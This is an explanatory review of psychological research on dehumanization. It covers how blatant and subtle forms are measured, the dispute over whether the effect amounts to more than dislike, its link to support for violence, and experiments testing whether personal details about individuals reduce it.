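# How to reduce dehumanization: individuation, contact, perspective-taking and appeals to common humanity

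## What is dehumanization, and how is it measured?

In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) showed 172 Americans a drawing of human evolution, with five silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human. For each of thirteen groups, participants moved a slider below the drawing to show how evolved they thought the average member was. The researchers converted the slider positions to ratings from 0 to 100. Average ratings were 91.5 for Americans, 91.9 for Europeans, 83.7 for Mexican immigrants, 80.9 for Arabs and 77.6 for Muslims.

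Half the participants gave Muslims 91 or more, and at least a quarter gave them 100, but another quarter put them at 60 or below. Most of the 14-point gap between Americans and Muslims therefore comes from a minority who rated Muslims far down the scale. The instructions, which mentioned that some people "seem no different than lower animals", do not appear to explain the gap. A separate sample of 96 Americans saw the drawing without instructions and gave nearly the same ratings, 91.0 for Americans and 77.5 for Muslims.

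Dehumanization means seeing or treating a person or group as less than fully human. People who openly rate a group as less human or less evolved than others show *blatant dehumanization*. In *subtle dehumanization*, a person grants a group fewer human traits, emotions or mental states without openly denying its humanity, and may not notice doing so. Early research, in the decades after the Second World War, studied the blatant form and its link to violence. Kteily and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which Albert Bandura and two co-workers had participants play teachers who punished groups of students with electric shocks. The participants gave stronger shocks when the experimenter had earlier described the students in dehumanizing terms. Research on the subtle form grew rapidly from around 2000, mostly in peaceful settings, such as how doctors see patients or how French-speaking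 and Flemish-speaking Belgians see each other.

### The main measures

Much of the work on subtle dehumanization uses lists of emotions. Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000), in *The emotional side of prejudice*, reasoned that people who think each group has its own essence, and who favour their *in-group* (a group they belong to), will consider their own group's essence superior. People regard some emotions as distinctively human. Vaes, Paladino and colleagues list love, hope, contempt and resentment among these "secondary" emotions. Joy and surprise are "primary" emotions, which people also see in animals. *Infrahumanization* is the tendency to attribute secondary emotions more to the in-group than to an *out-group* (a group one does not belong to).

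In some studies participants choose emotions from a list, and in others they rate them. Kteily and colleagues had 130 Americans rate, on sliders from 0 to 100, how well six secondary emotions (compassion, tenderness, hope, bitterness, regret and shame) characterized Americans and Arabs. The average rating was 8.9 points higher for Americans. Part of that gap might only mean that participants saw Americans as more emotional in general, so the researchers also collected ratings of six primary emotions, such as happiness and rage, and statistically controlled for the gap in those ratings.

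Three of the six secondary emotions are positive and three are negative, which should keep plain dislike from affecting the score. This balance may not be enough, because compassion and regret help people get along and repair quarrels, while rage does not. In *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children’s Evaluation*, Hui and Kung (2026) review evidence that many emotion lists mix up humanness with this kind of sociability. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference* addresses a version of the same doubt.

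Haslam (2006), in *Dehumanization*, extended the idea from emotions to traits and divided it in two, based on two senses of "human". The word can refer to what separates humans from other animals, or to what is central to humans, even if other creatures share it. Wings, he points out, are central to birds but don't reliably distinguish them from other animals, and curiosity may be central to people in the same way. In his terms, *uniquely human* traits include refinement, civility, self-control, moral sensibility and higher thought, while *human nature* traits include warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own.

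A group seen as lacking uniquely human traits seems coarse, childish and driven by appetite, like an animal, while a group seen as lacking human nature seems cold, rigid and interchangeable, like a machine. Haslam ties the animal-like view to disgust and contempt and the machine-like view to indifference, as when a hospital processes its patients. A person can deny a group one kind of trait and credit it with too much of the other. Kteily and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Bain and colleagues in which Anglo-Australians credited ethnic Chinese people with less human nature than their own group but more uniquely human traits.

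To score this, researchers list traits of each kind, have participants rate how well each trait describes the in-group and the out-group, and subtract one group's average from the other's. Kteily and colleagues used eight traits per kind, half of them flattering and half not ("humble" and "stingy" both counted as uniquely human). Four of the eight appeared on both lists, so the two scores overlapped. The scores were also unstable. When 57 of the participants who had rated Arabs answered again four months later, their scores for uniquely human traits were unrelated to their earlier ones (a correlation of -.02, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 none). The correlation was .24 for human nature traits, .46 for the emotion lists and .60 for the evolution drawing. Hui and Kung note that many other studies use lists of mostly pleasant human traits. A low score on such a list can simply mean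 that the participant does not much like the group.

The drawing of silhouettes is the *ascent scale*, the standard measure of blatant dehumanization. Its score is again usually a difference: someone who puts Americans at 100 and Arabs at 80 scores 20. The scale is short and its purpose is obvious, so a person who looks down on a group but doesn't want to admit it can slide the marker to 100. At least half of the participants put Americans at 100, so the scale also has little room to register differences among groups people think well of. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (*Denying Humanity*, 2018) think that most people use the scale as a metaphor for being "superior" in morals, mind or civilization, not as a claim about biology. They also report that ascent scores correlate at about .5 to .6 with scores for dislike, and researchers dispute how much the scale measures beyond dislike.

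Other researchers ask directly about *mind attribution*, which is crediting someone with thoughts, feelings, intentions and the capacity to suffer. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, an adult man, a chimpanzee, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot. Each survey covered one question, such as which character was more able to feel pain, and eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions. *Experience* covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. *Agency* covered seven, including self-control, planning, memory and thought.

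The two dimensions bear on different moral judgments. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of .82, compared with .22 for experience). The more experience they saw in it, the more reluctant they were to harm it (.85, compared with .26 for agency). So people who see a group as unable to plan excuse it, in a condescending way, while people who see it as unable to suffer are less reluctant to harm it.

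Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, call it premature to conclude that people divide mental life into just these two parts. Gray and colleagues asked people to compare very different beings, such as a frog and God. The answers may show how people think those beings differ without showing what people think a mind consists of. Ratings have another limitation that matters more for dehumanization. A participant must think about a homeless man’s mind to rate how much pain he can feel, so someone who walks past him every morning without a thought may still give a decent rating. Ratings can therefore miss a failure of *mentalizing*, which means working out what another person thinks, feels or wants. Some researchers measure mentalizing more directly by letting people describe someone freely and counting the words for mental states.

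Brain imaging is the other way to detect mentalizing without prompting it. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, becomes more active when people think about people than when they think about things. Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, scanned ten Princeton students while they viewed 48 photographs of people from eight social groups. The students said whether each picture made them feel pride, envy, pity or disgust. The researchers took the brain signal during each kind of photograph and subtracted the signal recorded while the student looked at a plain cross. Photographs of Olympic athletes, rich people and elderly people, among others, produced significant activity in the region, but photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not.

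The medial prefrontal cortex still responded to photographs of homeless people and addicts, though people often retell this result as if it had not. On a scale of effect size from 0 to 1, Harris and Fiske put that response at .34, against .47 to .57 for the other photographs. They measured it in the patches of cortex that the other photographs had activated, which biases the comparison toward a weaker response to homeless people and addicts. An independent researcher has since found the same reduced response, so the difference is probably real, but its meaning is less clear. The region is also more active when people judge others who resemble themselves, and Bruneau and colleagues point out that Princeton students may simply see addicts as very unlike themselves. In their own scans of 24 adults, ascent ratings were associated with activity in other regions, mainly the left inferior frontal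 and left inferior parietal cortex. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was associated with ratings of similarity to oneself, though only under a lenient statistical threshold.

### How far the measures agree

If all these methods measured one underlying attitude, people who scored high on one would score high on the rest. Kteily and colleagues gave several of them to the same participants in a series of samples. The table shows how strongly ascent scores correlated with each subtle score.

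| Who rated whom | Emotion lists | Uniquely human traits | Human nature traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans rating Arabs, first sample | .20 | -.08 | .30 |
| Americans rating Arabs, second sample | .17 | -.01 | .12 |
| Americans rating Arabs after the Boston Marathon bombings | .28 | .24 | .37 |
| Britons rating Muslims after the murder of a soldier | .15 | .20 | .38 |
| Hungarians rating Roma | .25 | not measured | not measured |

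None of these relationships is strong. Because the drawing has an ape at one end, Haslam's model implies that it should be most strongly related to the denial of uniquely human traits. But in all four samples with both trait measures, it was more strongly related to the denial of human nature. This is another reason not to rely heavily on the trait scores.

Different measures of dehumanization can also give different results. Blatant dehumanization of Arabs jumped right after the Boston bombings, but subtle dehumanization did not. In an earlier study, Hui and Kung found that Hong Kong children aged nine to twelve rated peers who did not conform to gender norms as more animal-like and used fewer mental-state words to describe them. In their 2026 study, they gave 235 children of the same age lists of emotions and traits, with the words this time balanced for pleasantness and sociability. These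 children attributed the same secondary emotions and human traits to conforming and nonconforming peers.

"Restoring full humanity" can mean several things. A person might stop ranking a group lower on the ladder, start to believe that its members feel regret, come to see them as warm rather than robotic, or merely begin to wonder what they are thinking. An intervention that achieves one of these may not achieve the others, so a report that it "reduced dehumanization" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

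### Reading the experiments

The clearest test of an intervention is a randomized experiment. Researchers randomly assign people either to receive the intervention or to join a *control group*, which receives nothing or something irrelevant. With enough people, this *random assignment* makes the two groups about equal in age, tolerance, hostility and other traits. If the groups differ afterwards by more than luck would explain, the intervention caused the difference.

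Researchers often cannot assign people to groups at random. A university, for example, can hardly draw lots for who joins an exchange programme with students in another country. Researchers then run a *quasi-experiment*, in which they compare students who joined with similar students who did not, usually measuring both groups before and after the programme. Because the joiners chose to take part, they may have been warming to foreigners anyway, and statistical adjustment cannot fully rule that out.

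Researchers report the size of a difference as an *effect size*. The most common one, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the *standard deviation*, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. Dividing by it makes a result on a 7-point scale comparable with one on a 100-point scale. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

*Exploring Different Psychological Processes in a Media Intervention That Reduces Dehumanization* (Gallardo, Moore-Berg and Hameiri, 2023) reports a trial of short media interventions about Muslims. Non-Muslim participants rated Muslims and Christians from 1 to 7 on fifteen traits. These were far blunter than the traits on the subtle lists and included "savage", "primitive" and "barbaric". The researchers reversed the scores for flattering traits, such as "refined", so that a higher number always meant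 a more dehumanizing view, and took the difference between each participant's average ratings of the two groups. They did the same with the ascent ratings, which gave each participant two scores for how much less human Muslims seemed to them than Christians.

One of these scores is in trait points and the other in ascent points, so the ascent score would dominate a raw sum. The researchers therefore *standardized* each score by subtracting the sample average and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, if a hypothetical participant has a trait gap of 0.5, and the sample averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0, her standardized trait score is 0.3. If her ascent gap is 15, and the sample averages 5 with a standard deviation of 20, her standardized ascent score is 0.5. Her combined score is the average of the two, 0.4. Combining the measures was defensible because they correlated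 at .65, much more strongly than the ascent scale correlates with the subtle lists.

On this combined score the 218 control participants averaged 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.99, and the 210 treated participants averaged -0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.95. The difference between the averages is 0.07 - (-0.17) = 0.24. Pooling the two standard deviations, with each group weighted by its size, gives

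√[(217 × 0.99² + 209 × 0.95²) / 426] ≈ 0.97

and so

d = 0.24 / 0.97 ≈ 0.25.

With a d of 0.25, a randomly chosen treated person would have a less dehumanizing score than a randomly chosen control person about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the intervention had no effect. If ascent gaps varied as much as they did among the Americans who rated Arabs (a standard deviation of 21), that effect would be about five points on the ascent scale. Any single estimate like this depends a good deal on chance, and with groups of this size, the data fit a true d anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.44.

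A score of zero is the sample's average, so a group at -0.17 may still rate Muslims as less human than Christians. The score is the gap between ratings of the two groups, so it can fall because people rate Muslims as more human or because they rate Christians as less human.

In most studies, researchers measure people minutes after the intervention. In a *follow-up*, they measure the same people again weeks or months later, which is the only way to learn whether any effect lasted. Some participants always drop out. Gallardo and colleagues got answers from 313 of 428 participants a month later, and younger people dropped out more often. Drop-out is most harmful to the results when it differs between the treated and control groups, because random assignment then no longer makes the groups comparable. In this trial, it did not differ significantly. A follow-up with few people can also miss a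 small effect that remains.

Researchers have tried four broad types of intervention. In *individuation*, people learn personal details about someone, such as tastes or habits, so that they see a particular person instead of a group label. *Intergroup contact* brings members of different groups together, face to face or online. In its indirect forms, people imagine such a meeting, watch one, or hear that a friend has friends in the other group. In *perspective-taking*, people imagine what another person thinks and feels, and in the related *perspective-getting*, they hear it from that person. *Common-humanity framing* describes people in both groups as members of a single group, human beings.

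## Is dehumanization more than dislike?

If an intervention raises a group's average rating on the ascent scale from 75 to 80, participants may now credit the group's members with fuller minds. Or they may dislike them less and have only the scale to show it. In that case, the intervention has reduced ordinary prejudice. That is worth doing, but it can be explained without a theory of dehumanization, and a message about shared humanity has no special advantage over anything else that makes people like each other.

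### The case for plain dislike

Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, splits the standard view into two claims and doubts both. The first is that people see the victims of group violence as similar to animals or objects. The second is that seeing victims this way makes people less reluctant to hurt them.

Much of the evidence for the first claim is propaganda that calls people rats, lice or snakes. Rwandan propagandists, for example, called Tutsis snakes. But people also compare themselves to animals, as American revolutionaries did when they put a rattlesnake on their own flag. In laboratory tests white Americans associate black Americans with apes, but associating two things is weaker than believing they are alike. A rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without trying to eat the square. Propagandists also make charges that only fit humans. In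 a Nazi tract of 1939, Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers.

Over expects the same of the subtler measures. People who call drug addicts greedy and weak-willed are thinking about addicts' minds, although they think badly of them. Bad qualities can also be distinctively human. People may mention civility and reason when asked how humans differ from animals, but they would probably mention greed and spite if asked how humans differ from angels, and they readily see greed and spite in out-groups.

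Against the second claim, she points out that parents adore babies, who have neither refinement nor reason, and that Britons give more to the main animal-welfare charity than to the best-known charity for homeless people. She also argues that some groups suffer because of human qualities that others see in them, such as treachery, since only a human can be a traitor. Perpetrators humiliate their victims and make them watch each other die, which would be pointless with rats. She sees animal names as just efficient insults, with "louse" conveying that a group is dirty, dangerous, low in status and all alike. Calling a group dolphins would be odd but hardly offensive, even though dolphins are no more human than lice.

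Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) reply in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that Over attacks a straw man. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) welcome some of her questions but also think she exaggerates what researchers claim.

The examples of babies and dolphins count only against a version of the theory in which seeing a creature as less than human is enough to endanger it. The point about human vices is harder to answer, and researchers have tested it.

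In *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) first asked 30 people to rate how far sixty traits set humans apart from other species, from robots and from angels. These raters judged "corrupt" to be as human as "cultured" when the comparison was with other species, and nearly all of the twenty traits they rated most human compared with angels were faults. The researchers then picked ten good and ten bad traits that the raters had judged equally human. In late 2019 they asked 130 UK residents how well each trait described Brexiters and Remainers. Participants attributed the good traits more to their own side and the bad ones more to the other side, but the two sides scored about the same across all twenty traits. The same pattern held for immigrants and criminals.

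The same 130 people did rate the other side lower on the ascent scale (d = 0.70), but their gap in liking was much larger (d = 1.77). The experiment therefore undermines the trait lists but does not settle what the ascent scale measures. The trait result is also disputed, and *Dehumanization after all* defends the trait-based account.

Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, ran thirteen experiments with 1,690 people to test whether emotion lists balanced for pleasantness still confound humanness with sociability. With the usual lists, the infrahumanization effect broadly reappeared. When the lists included antisocial human emotions, participants attributed fewer prosocial emotions and more antisocial ones to out-groups, but did not deny them human emotions in general. This matters for interventions because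 several studies of how to improve group relations use infrahumanization as their outcome.

### Does guilt make victims seem less human?

Some researchers think people also dehumanize a group after harming it, to ease their guilt. In two earlier papers, participants credited a group with fewer uniquely human emotions after reading that their own group had harmed it. Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, note that those papers relied partly on small student samples and on differences that were not always statistically significant. They ran three new preregistered studies of 252 UK residents each, publicly fixing their plans before collecting data.

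In the first study, one group read that climate change was harming the residents of Lagos and that people in the UK shared the blame. A second group read about the same harm but with the blame placed on oil companies, and a third read about Lagos with no mention of harm. The first group felt more responsible than the second (63 against 44 on a 100-point scale). But the two groups' ratings of uniquely human emotions did not differ significantly: 54 against 51 for pleasant ones such as hope, and 44 against 45 for unpleasant ones such as shame. A study of textile workers and a third study with 64 emotions also found no effect of responsibility. The earlier papers dealt with genocide and colonial conquest, so guilt may still have this effect after atrocities.

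Mentioning the harm did raise the average rating for unpleasant emotions that people share with animals, such as fear and sadness, from 43 to 68. Uniquely human emotions averaged 48 or 49 in all three groups, so their shortfall relative to shared emotions grew from about 4 points to about 11. A charity film could therefore worsen a group's infrahumanization score merely by convincing viewers that the group's members are frightened and sad.

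### Punishers want a victim with a mind

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), Rai, Valdesolo and Graham argue that the effect of dehumanization depends on the motive for violence. In *instrumental* violence, the perpetrator hurts someone to get something else, such as money. In *moral* violence, the perpetrator believes that the victim deserves it. Punishment makes little sense unless the victim can form intentions, feel pain and understand what the pain is for. Denying that a victim has a mind should therefore make instrumental violence easier, but not moral violence.

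To keep insults out of the measure, the researchers asked only about mental capacities, such as planning, pain, love and hatred. Among 187 Americans, those who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal experiments (a correlation of -.39). How much mind they saw in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to their approval of executions and killing in war (-.01). The researchers then asked another 101 people about just one practice, drone strikes. People who saw less mind in the victims approved more of the strikes when the question mentioned dead Iraqi civilians (-.34), but not when it mentioned dead terrorists (.11, not significant).

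The causal evidence is weaker. In the third experiment, 363 people imagined breaking a stranger's thumb. Some read about "John", who was ambitious and imaginative but insecure, and others read only about "a man". For two million dollars, people were more willing to hurt the anonymous man (4.64 on a 7-point scale) than John (3.90). When the motive was to punish him for recruiting poor women into prostitution, the description made no difference (4.04 against 4.13). However, the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant (p = .086).

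In the last experiment, the stranger was asleep, and people normally see less mind in a sleeper. Participants who imagined pricking a cruel sleeper's finger as a punishment rated his mind at 3.60 out of 5, compared with 2.98 among those who only pictured him. Imagining the same act for ten dollars did not raise the rating. The wish to punish seems to have led people to see more mind. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the work, from 2024.

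### The evidence for a separate effect

Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) give the fullest reply to the sceptics in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*. They agree that people who dehumanize a group usually dislike it too, but ask whether dehumanization still predicts support for violence among people who dislike the group equally.

They began with a *meta-analysis*, pooling the results of 120 existing studies with 128,022 participants. Support for violence correlated at .35 with blatant dehumanization and at .16 with dislike, and dehumanization and dislike correlated at .40 with each other. The researchers then entered both predictors into one model, where each coefficient is the change in support, in standard deviations, when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. The coefficient was .30 for dehumanization (95% confidence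 interval .21 to .42) and .04 for dislike (-.09 to .15).

That evidence is less decisive than it looks, because most of the dislike measures were only ratings of how warm or cold people felt. A weak measure of dislike makes dehumanization look more important than it is. These ratings correlated at .09 with support for violence, compared with .25 for strong emotions such as anger and .33 for prejudiced attitudes.

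The researchers therefore surveyed 3,773 people in the United States and in three foreign conflicts, using much better measures of dislike. Participants rated their coldness, contempt, anger, disgust and hatred toward a group, and how immoral and stupid they thought it was. They also said whether they supported acts such as executing prisoners, bombing cities or killing everyone in the group. The table gives the correlation between dehumanization and support for violence, and the coefficient with dislike and other characteristics held constant.

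| Who rated whom | Participants | Correlation | Coefficient after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians rating Russians | 534 | .47 | .40 |
| Americans rating Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles | 396 | .64 | .36 |
| Palestinians rating Israelis | 426 | .54 | .35 |
| Israelis rating Palestinians | 900 | .61 | .31 |
| Russians rating Ukrainians | 548 | .48 | .25 |
| Indian Muslims rating Hindus | 485 | .55 | .25 |
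| Indian Hindus rating Muslims | 484 | .46 | .14 |

Dislike accounts for a good part of the raw relationship, but some of the relationship remains in every sample. Dehumanization was a significantly stronger predictor than the rival measure in 69% of head-to-head comparisons, and the two did not differ significantly in the rest. These comparisons slightly overstate dehumanization's advantage, because the dislike measures overlap and split their predictive power.

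In every sample except the Palestinian one, Landry and colleagues also asked participants who had rated a group at 70 or below on the ascent scale whether they meant their answer literally or as a way to express some other attitude. Of these 1,180 people, 59% chose "literal", ranging from 42% of the Russians to 67% of the Ukrainians. Among people with equal dehumanization scores and equal dislike, those who chose "literal" supported violence by 0.41 points more on a 7-point scale than those who chose "metaphorical". But the literal option asked whether "in some sense" they believed the group was truly less than human, which leaves room for a moral judgment, and many who chose it explained that the group was evil or depraved. Phillips, in *‘They’re Not True Humans’*, argues that people can think of someone as human in one sense and deny it in another, and that beliefs about moral character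 drive the denial.

The reply ends with an experiment on 753 Americans. A randomly chosen 341 read a news article and watched videos in which Russian soldiers described disobeying orders and regretting the invasion of Ukraine, while the other 412 saw no material. The material reduced dehumanization of Russian soldiers (d = 0.48) and support for war crimes against them (d = 0.40), as well as every measure of dislike.

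To separate these changes, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which statistically divides an effect among its possible routes. Of a total effect of -.33 on support for war crimes, -.24 ran through dehumanization, more than through any measure of dislike. This evidence is weaker than the word "experiment" suggests, because the researchers randomized who saw the soldiers but not whose dehumanization fell while their dislike stayed the same. They also measured everything in one sitting, so they could not establish which attitude changed first.

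Blatant dehumanization thus predicts support for violence even after accounting for dislike, though whether it causes that support is less certain. Americans who rated terrorists and paedophiles as less human were more supportive of killing them, which is a clear case of moral violence. This does not refute Rai and colleagues, who found no link between support for killing terrorists and how much mind people saw in them. Both findings make sense if low ascent ratings mainly reflect contempt for a group's moral standing, much more than beliefs about how much its members think or feel.

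### What intervention studies need to measure

A higher ascent rating is therefore poor evidence that people see more mind in a group. Researchers who claim such a change should ask about mental capacities directly, or count mental-state words. They should also measure the same participants' liking for the group, along with anger, disgust and judgments of immorality. A single question about warmth is too weak a control. Reporting the effect on each measure side by side is most informative. Adjusting the humanness score for liking afterwards is riskier, because the intervention may have changed both.

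Trait and emotion lists should include human vices such as spite and jealousy, and researchers should report fear and sadness separately when their material describes suffering. The blunt trait words in the trial by Gallardo and colleagues are insults as well as denials of humanity, so greater liking alone could have lowered part of the dehumanization score.

Even a real increase in perceived mind does not necessarily make people kinder. Rivals study each other's minds to win, and Over warns that asking people to reflect on an out-group's humanity could backfire if they dwell on the group's supposed malice. If Rai and colleagues are right, seeing more mind should help most when people are indifferent to a group, such as sweatshop workers or refugees, and least when they want revenge. The film about Russian soldiers worked on people with some desire for revenge, but this may be because it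 showed the soldiers refusing orders and feeling remorse. Footage of soldiers boasting about the invasion would have revealed just as much mind without giving viewers those reasons to be kinder.

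## Does learning about an individual restore attention to their mind?

Someone who knows only that a man is a refugee can judge him by little except her opinion of refugees. If she learns that he repairs clocks and worries about his sister's exams, she may begin to consider what he wants or remembers, and individuation relies on this shift.

The standard account of how people move from judging someone by a category to judging him as an individual is the *continuum model* of impression formation, which Susan Fiske and Steven Neuberg proposed in 1990. In this model, a perceiver almost immediately categorizes a stranger by whatever stands out, such as his age or his cardboard sign. If he doesn't matter to her, she stops there, and her impression of him is just her opinion of the category. If she has a motive to go further, such as having to work with him, she pays attention to his other features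 and checks whether they fit the category. She keeps the category if they fit and otherwise tries another, often a narrower one such as "homeless veteran". She builds an impression detail by detail only when no category fits.

Personal details should therefore have no effect on an inattentive perceiver, and details that match the stereotype may only confirm it. Experimenters pay people to read the details, which guarantees a degree of attention that passersby may not give a man on the pavement.

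The label alone may also lead people to see less mind in someone. Morewedge (2013) proposed in *Lost in the crowd* that people credit someone with less mind when they see him as part of a cohesive group than when they see him as an individual.

### Guessing what a stranger likes to eat

Harris and Fiske used the *stereotype content model* to choose the photographs for their 2006 experiment. The model sorts groups by warmth (whether they seem to mean well) and competence. Middle-class Americans and Olympic athletes rank high on both and evoke pride. Rich people and business professionals seem competent but cold, and evoke envy, while elderly and disabled people seem warm but incompetent, and evoke pity. Homeless people and drug addicts rank low on both and evoke disgust. Photographs of homeless people and addicts produced the weakest response in the medial prefrontal cortex, which responds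 more to people than to things.

A year later the same researchers tried to strengthen that response. *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC* (Harris and Fiske, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants in a scanner either estimated a person's age or judged what food the person would like. An observer can estimate age from a face without considering the person's mind, but a food preference is part of that mind. The food judgments produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex than the age judgments.

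Even with the food question, the region responded less to groups that evoke disgust, and the same kind of judgment activated a different brain area for them than for other groups. The participants were also only guessing, so they learned nothing about anyone. The experimenters had changed the perceiver's goal, which is the motive in the continuum model, and the effect might vanish once nobody asks the question. Harris and Fiske mention similar unpublished scans of white participants looking at black faces. The amygdala and insula, which they link to vigilance and arousal, were active when participants treated the faces as members of a category, but not when they treated them as individuals.

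More activity in this region doesn't prove that a participant thought about a mind. That inference would be safe only if nothing else activated the region, and Harris and Fiske say they do not claim that its function is purely social. In their experiments, ten students saw photographs of people, and another twelve saw objects that evoked the same four emotions, including vomit, a space shuttle and a stack of money. The envied objects (the money and a sports car) produced a small but significant response in the region. The students explained that they envied the owner. That may well be true, but it also shows how easily researchers can attribute an unexpected activation to thoughts about minds.

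The region also becomes more active when people think about themselves, and a student guessing whether a stranger likes carrots may simply consult his own taste. The 2006 estimates are also imprecise because there were so few participants.

Other brain recordings are also inconclusive. *The good, the bad, and the in-between* reports a scalp-electrode experiment in which pairs of groups from the disgust category produced a larger wave of a kind that researchers associate with stereotyping. This is consistent with perceivers thinking only about a person's group, but the wave does not measure how much mind they attribute to that person.

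### A day in the life of Alex

*Bridging the Divide* (Koetke, Conrique and Schumann, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments that used questionnaires to measure how much humanness and mind 1,389 American liberals and conservatives attributed to others. In the first, 597 people read about a woman called Alex, who was on either their own political side or the other. Some read 43 words that gave little more than her politics, while others read about 750 words on a day in her life, covering her social roles and personality. Among participants from the opposite side, the longer text raised Alex's average ascent rating from 88.8 to 93.3.

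It made no difference whether people learned Alex's politics or the personal details first. The researchers had expected the details to work less well when the politics came first, because early information tends to dominate an impression. An impression that starts with a political label is thus not always fixed, at least when people go on to read hundreds of words about the person.

Readers of the longer text also spent more time on Alex. The second experiment, with 395 people, therefore used a control text that was just as long but described mundane events and revealed little about her. The third experiment, with 397 people, used an imitation Twitter feed, in which the control group saw one political tweet and the others saw the same tweet plus five personal ones. The table shows how people rated Alex when she was on the other political side. The effect sizes are approximate and assume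 groups of equal size.

| Rating of a political opponent | Control | With personal details | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: ascent scale (0 to 100) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 0.3 |
| Second experiment: negative feeling (1 to 9) | 4.35 | 2.80 | 1.0 |
| Second experiment: morality (1 to 7) | 4.64 | 5.68 | 0.9 |
| Third experiment: mental capacities (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 5.64 | 0.5 |
| Third experiment: human traits (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 5.03 | 0.8 |
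| Third experiment: negative feeling (1 to 9) | 5.51 | 3.87 | 0.8 |
| Third experiment: morality (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 5.01 | 0.6 |

The mental capacities row is the most relevant because its six questions, adapted from Gray and colleagues, concern agency and experience, such as planning and feeling pleasure. People attributed more mental capacity to an opponent after reading the personal tweets. Their ratings of Alex hardly changed when Alex was on their own side (5.88 to 5.91), so the gap between ratings of the two sides shrank from 0.80 to 0.27 points.

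One of the personal tweets, though, described a personality quiz that had found Alex thoughtful, introverted and trusting. Participants who then gave Alex a high score for thinking may only have been repeating that tweet. Such ratings also don't show whether people would have considered Alex's mind without being asked.

Dislike fell more than perceived mind rose, by about three times as many standard deviations in the second experiment. This is partly because control participants already averaged 89 on the ascent scale, which left little room for an increase. Still, most of the texts' effect looks like ordinary liking. The details were mildly positive or neutral, and Koetke and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as negative details accumulate. The benefit does not depend on displacing a hostile label. In the second experiment, the personal story also raised Alex's ascent rating among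 participants who never learned her politics, from 92.9 to 97.3, so people may just prefer someone they know something about.

In the third experiment, participants also replied to a tweet in which Alex took a position on taxes. Two raters, who did not know which feed each participant had seen, scored the replies for antagonism on a 7-point scale. The average was 1.48 in the control group and 1.34 among people who had seen the personal tweets, a barely significant difference (p = .039). Without seven unusually hostile replies, six of them from people who had seen only an opponent's political tweet, the difference was not significant (p = .344). Koetke and colleagues reasonably argue that an intervention should prevent such replies, but seven are too few to establish an effect on behaviour.

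### One personal sentence and a division of money

*The hidden cost of humanization*, by Lee, Kranton and Huettel, provides better evidence on behaviour. It reports two experiments, each with 76 people from Duke University and the surrounding area. Participants played a *dictator game*, in which one person receives points and decides how many to give to another, who has no say. The recipients were real people who had earlier filled in a survey. At the end, the researchers paid out a few randomly chosen rounds at a dollar per 100 points, so the stakes were real but small.

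A computer compared each participant's answers on five political issues, such as abortion and gun control, with the recipients' answers. The recipients whose answers matched most closely became the political in-group, and those whose answers differed most became the out-group. The researchers used the same method to form a second, arbitrary pair of groups from preferences for abstract paintings and lines of poetry.

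In every round with groups, the participant saw the recipient's group, labeled "own" or "other", and one sentence from the recipient's survey. In some rounds, the sentence answered one of the questions that had defined the groups, so it only repeated the label. In others, it answered an icebreaker question, such as what the recipient had wanted to be as a child. Each participant made 240 of these decisions, after 30 control rounds with no group or sentence. The table shows the average share of points that participants gave away.

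| Recipient | First experiment: group sentence | First experiment: personal sentence | Second experiment: group sentence | Second experiment: personal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political out-group | 23% | 29% | 16% | 21% |
| Political in-group | 40% | 34% | 31% | 25% |
| Arbitrary out-group | 30% | 31% | 23% | 24% |
| Arbitrary in-group | 36% | 32% | 27% | 25% |

The personal sentence cut the gap in giving between political in-group and out-group members from 17 points to 5 in the first experiment and from 15 to 4 in the second. Out-group members received more and in-group members less, and both changes were significant in both experiments. In the arbitrary groups, giving to in-group members fell significantly in both experiments, but the rise of about one point for out-group members was not significant in either.

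Averaged over the two political groups, participants gave away 31.5% in the first experiment and about 23% in the second, whichever kind of sentence they saw. The personal sentence changed how they divided their giving between the groups, but not the average amount. Recipients in the control rounds, who had no political label, received 33% and 27%. Political in-group members with a personal sentence received about the same (34% and 25%), so they lost the bonus for belonging to the group.

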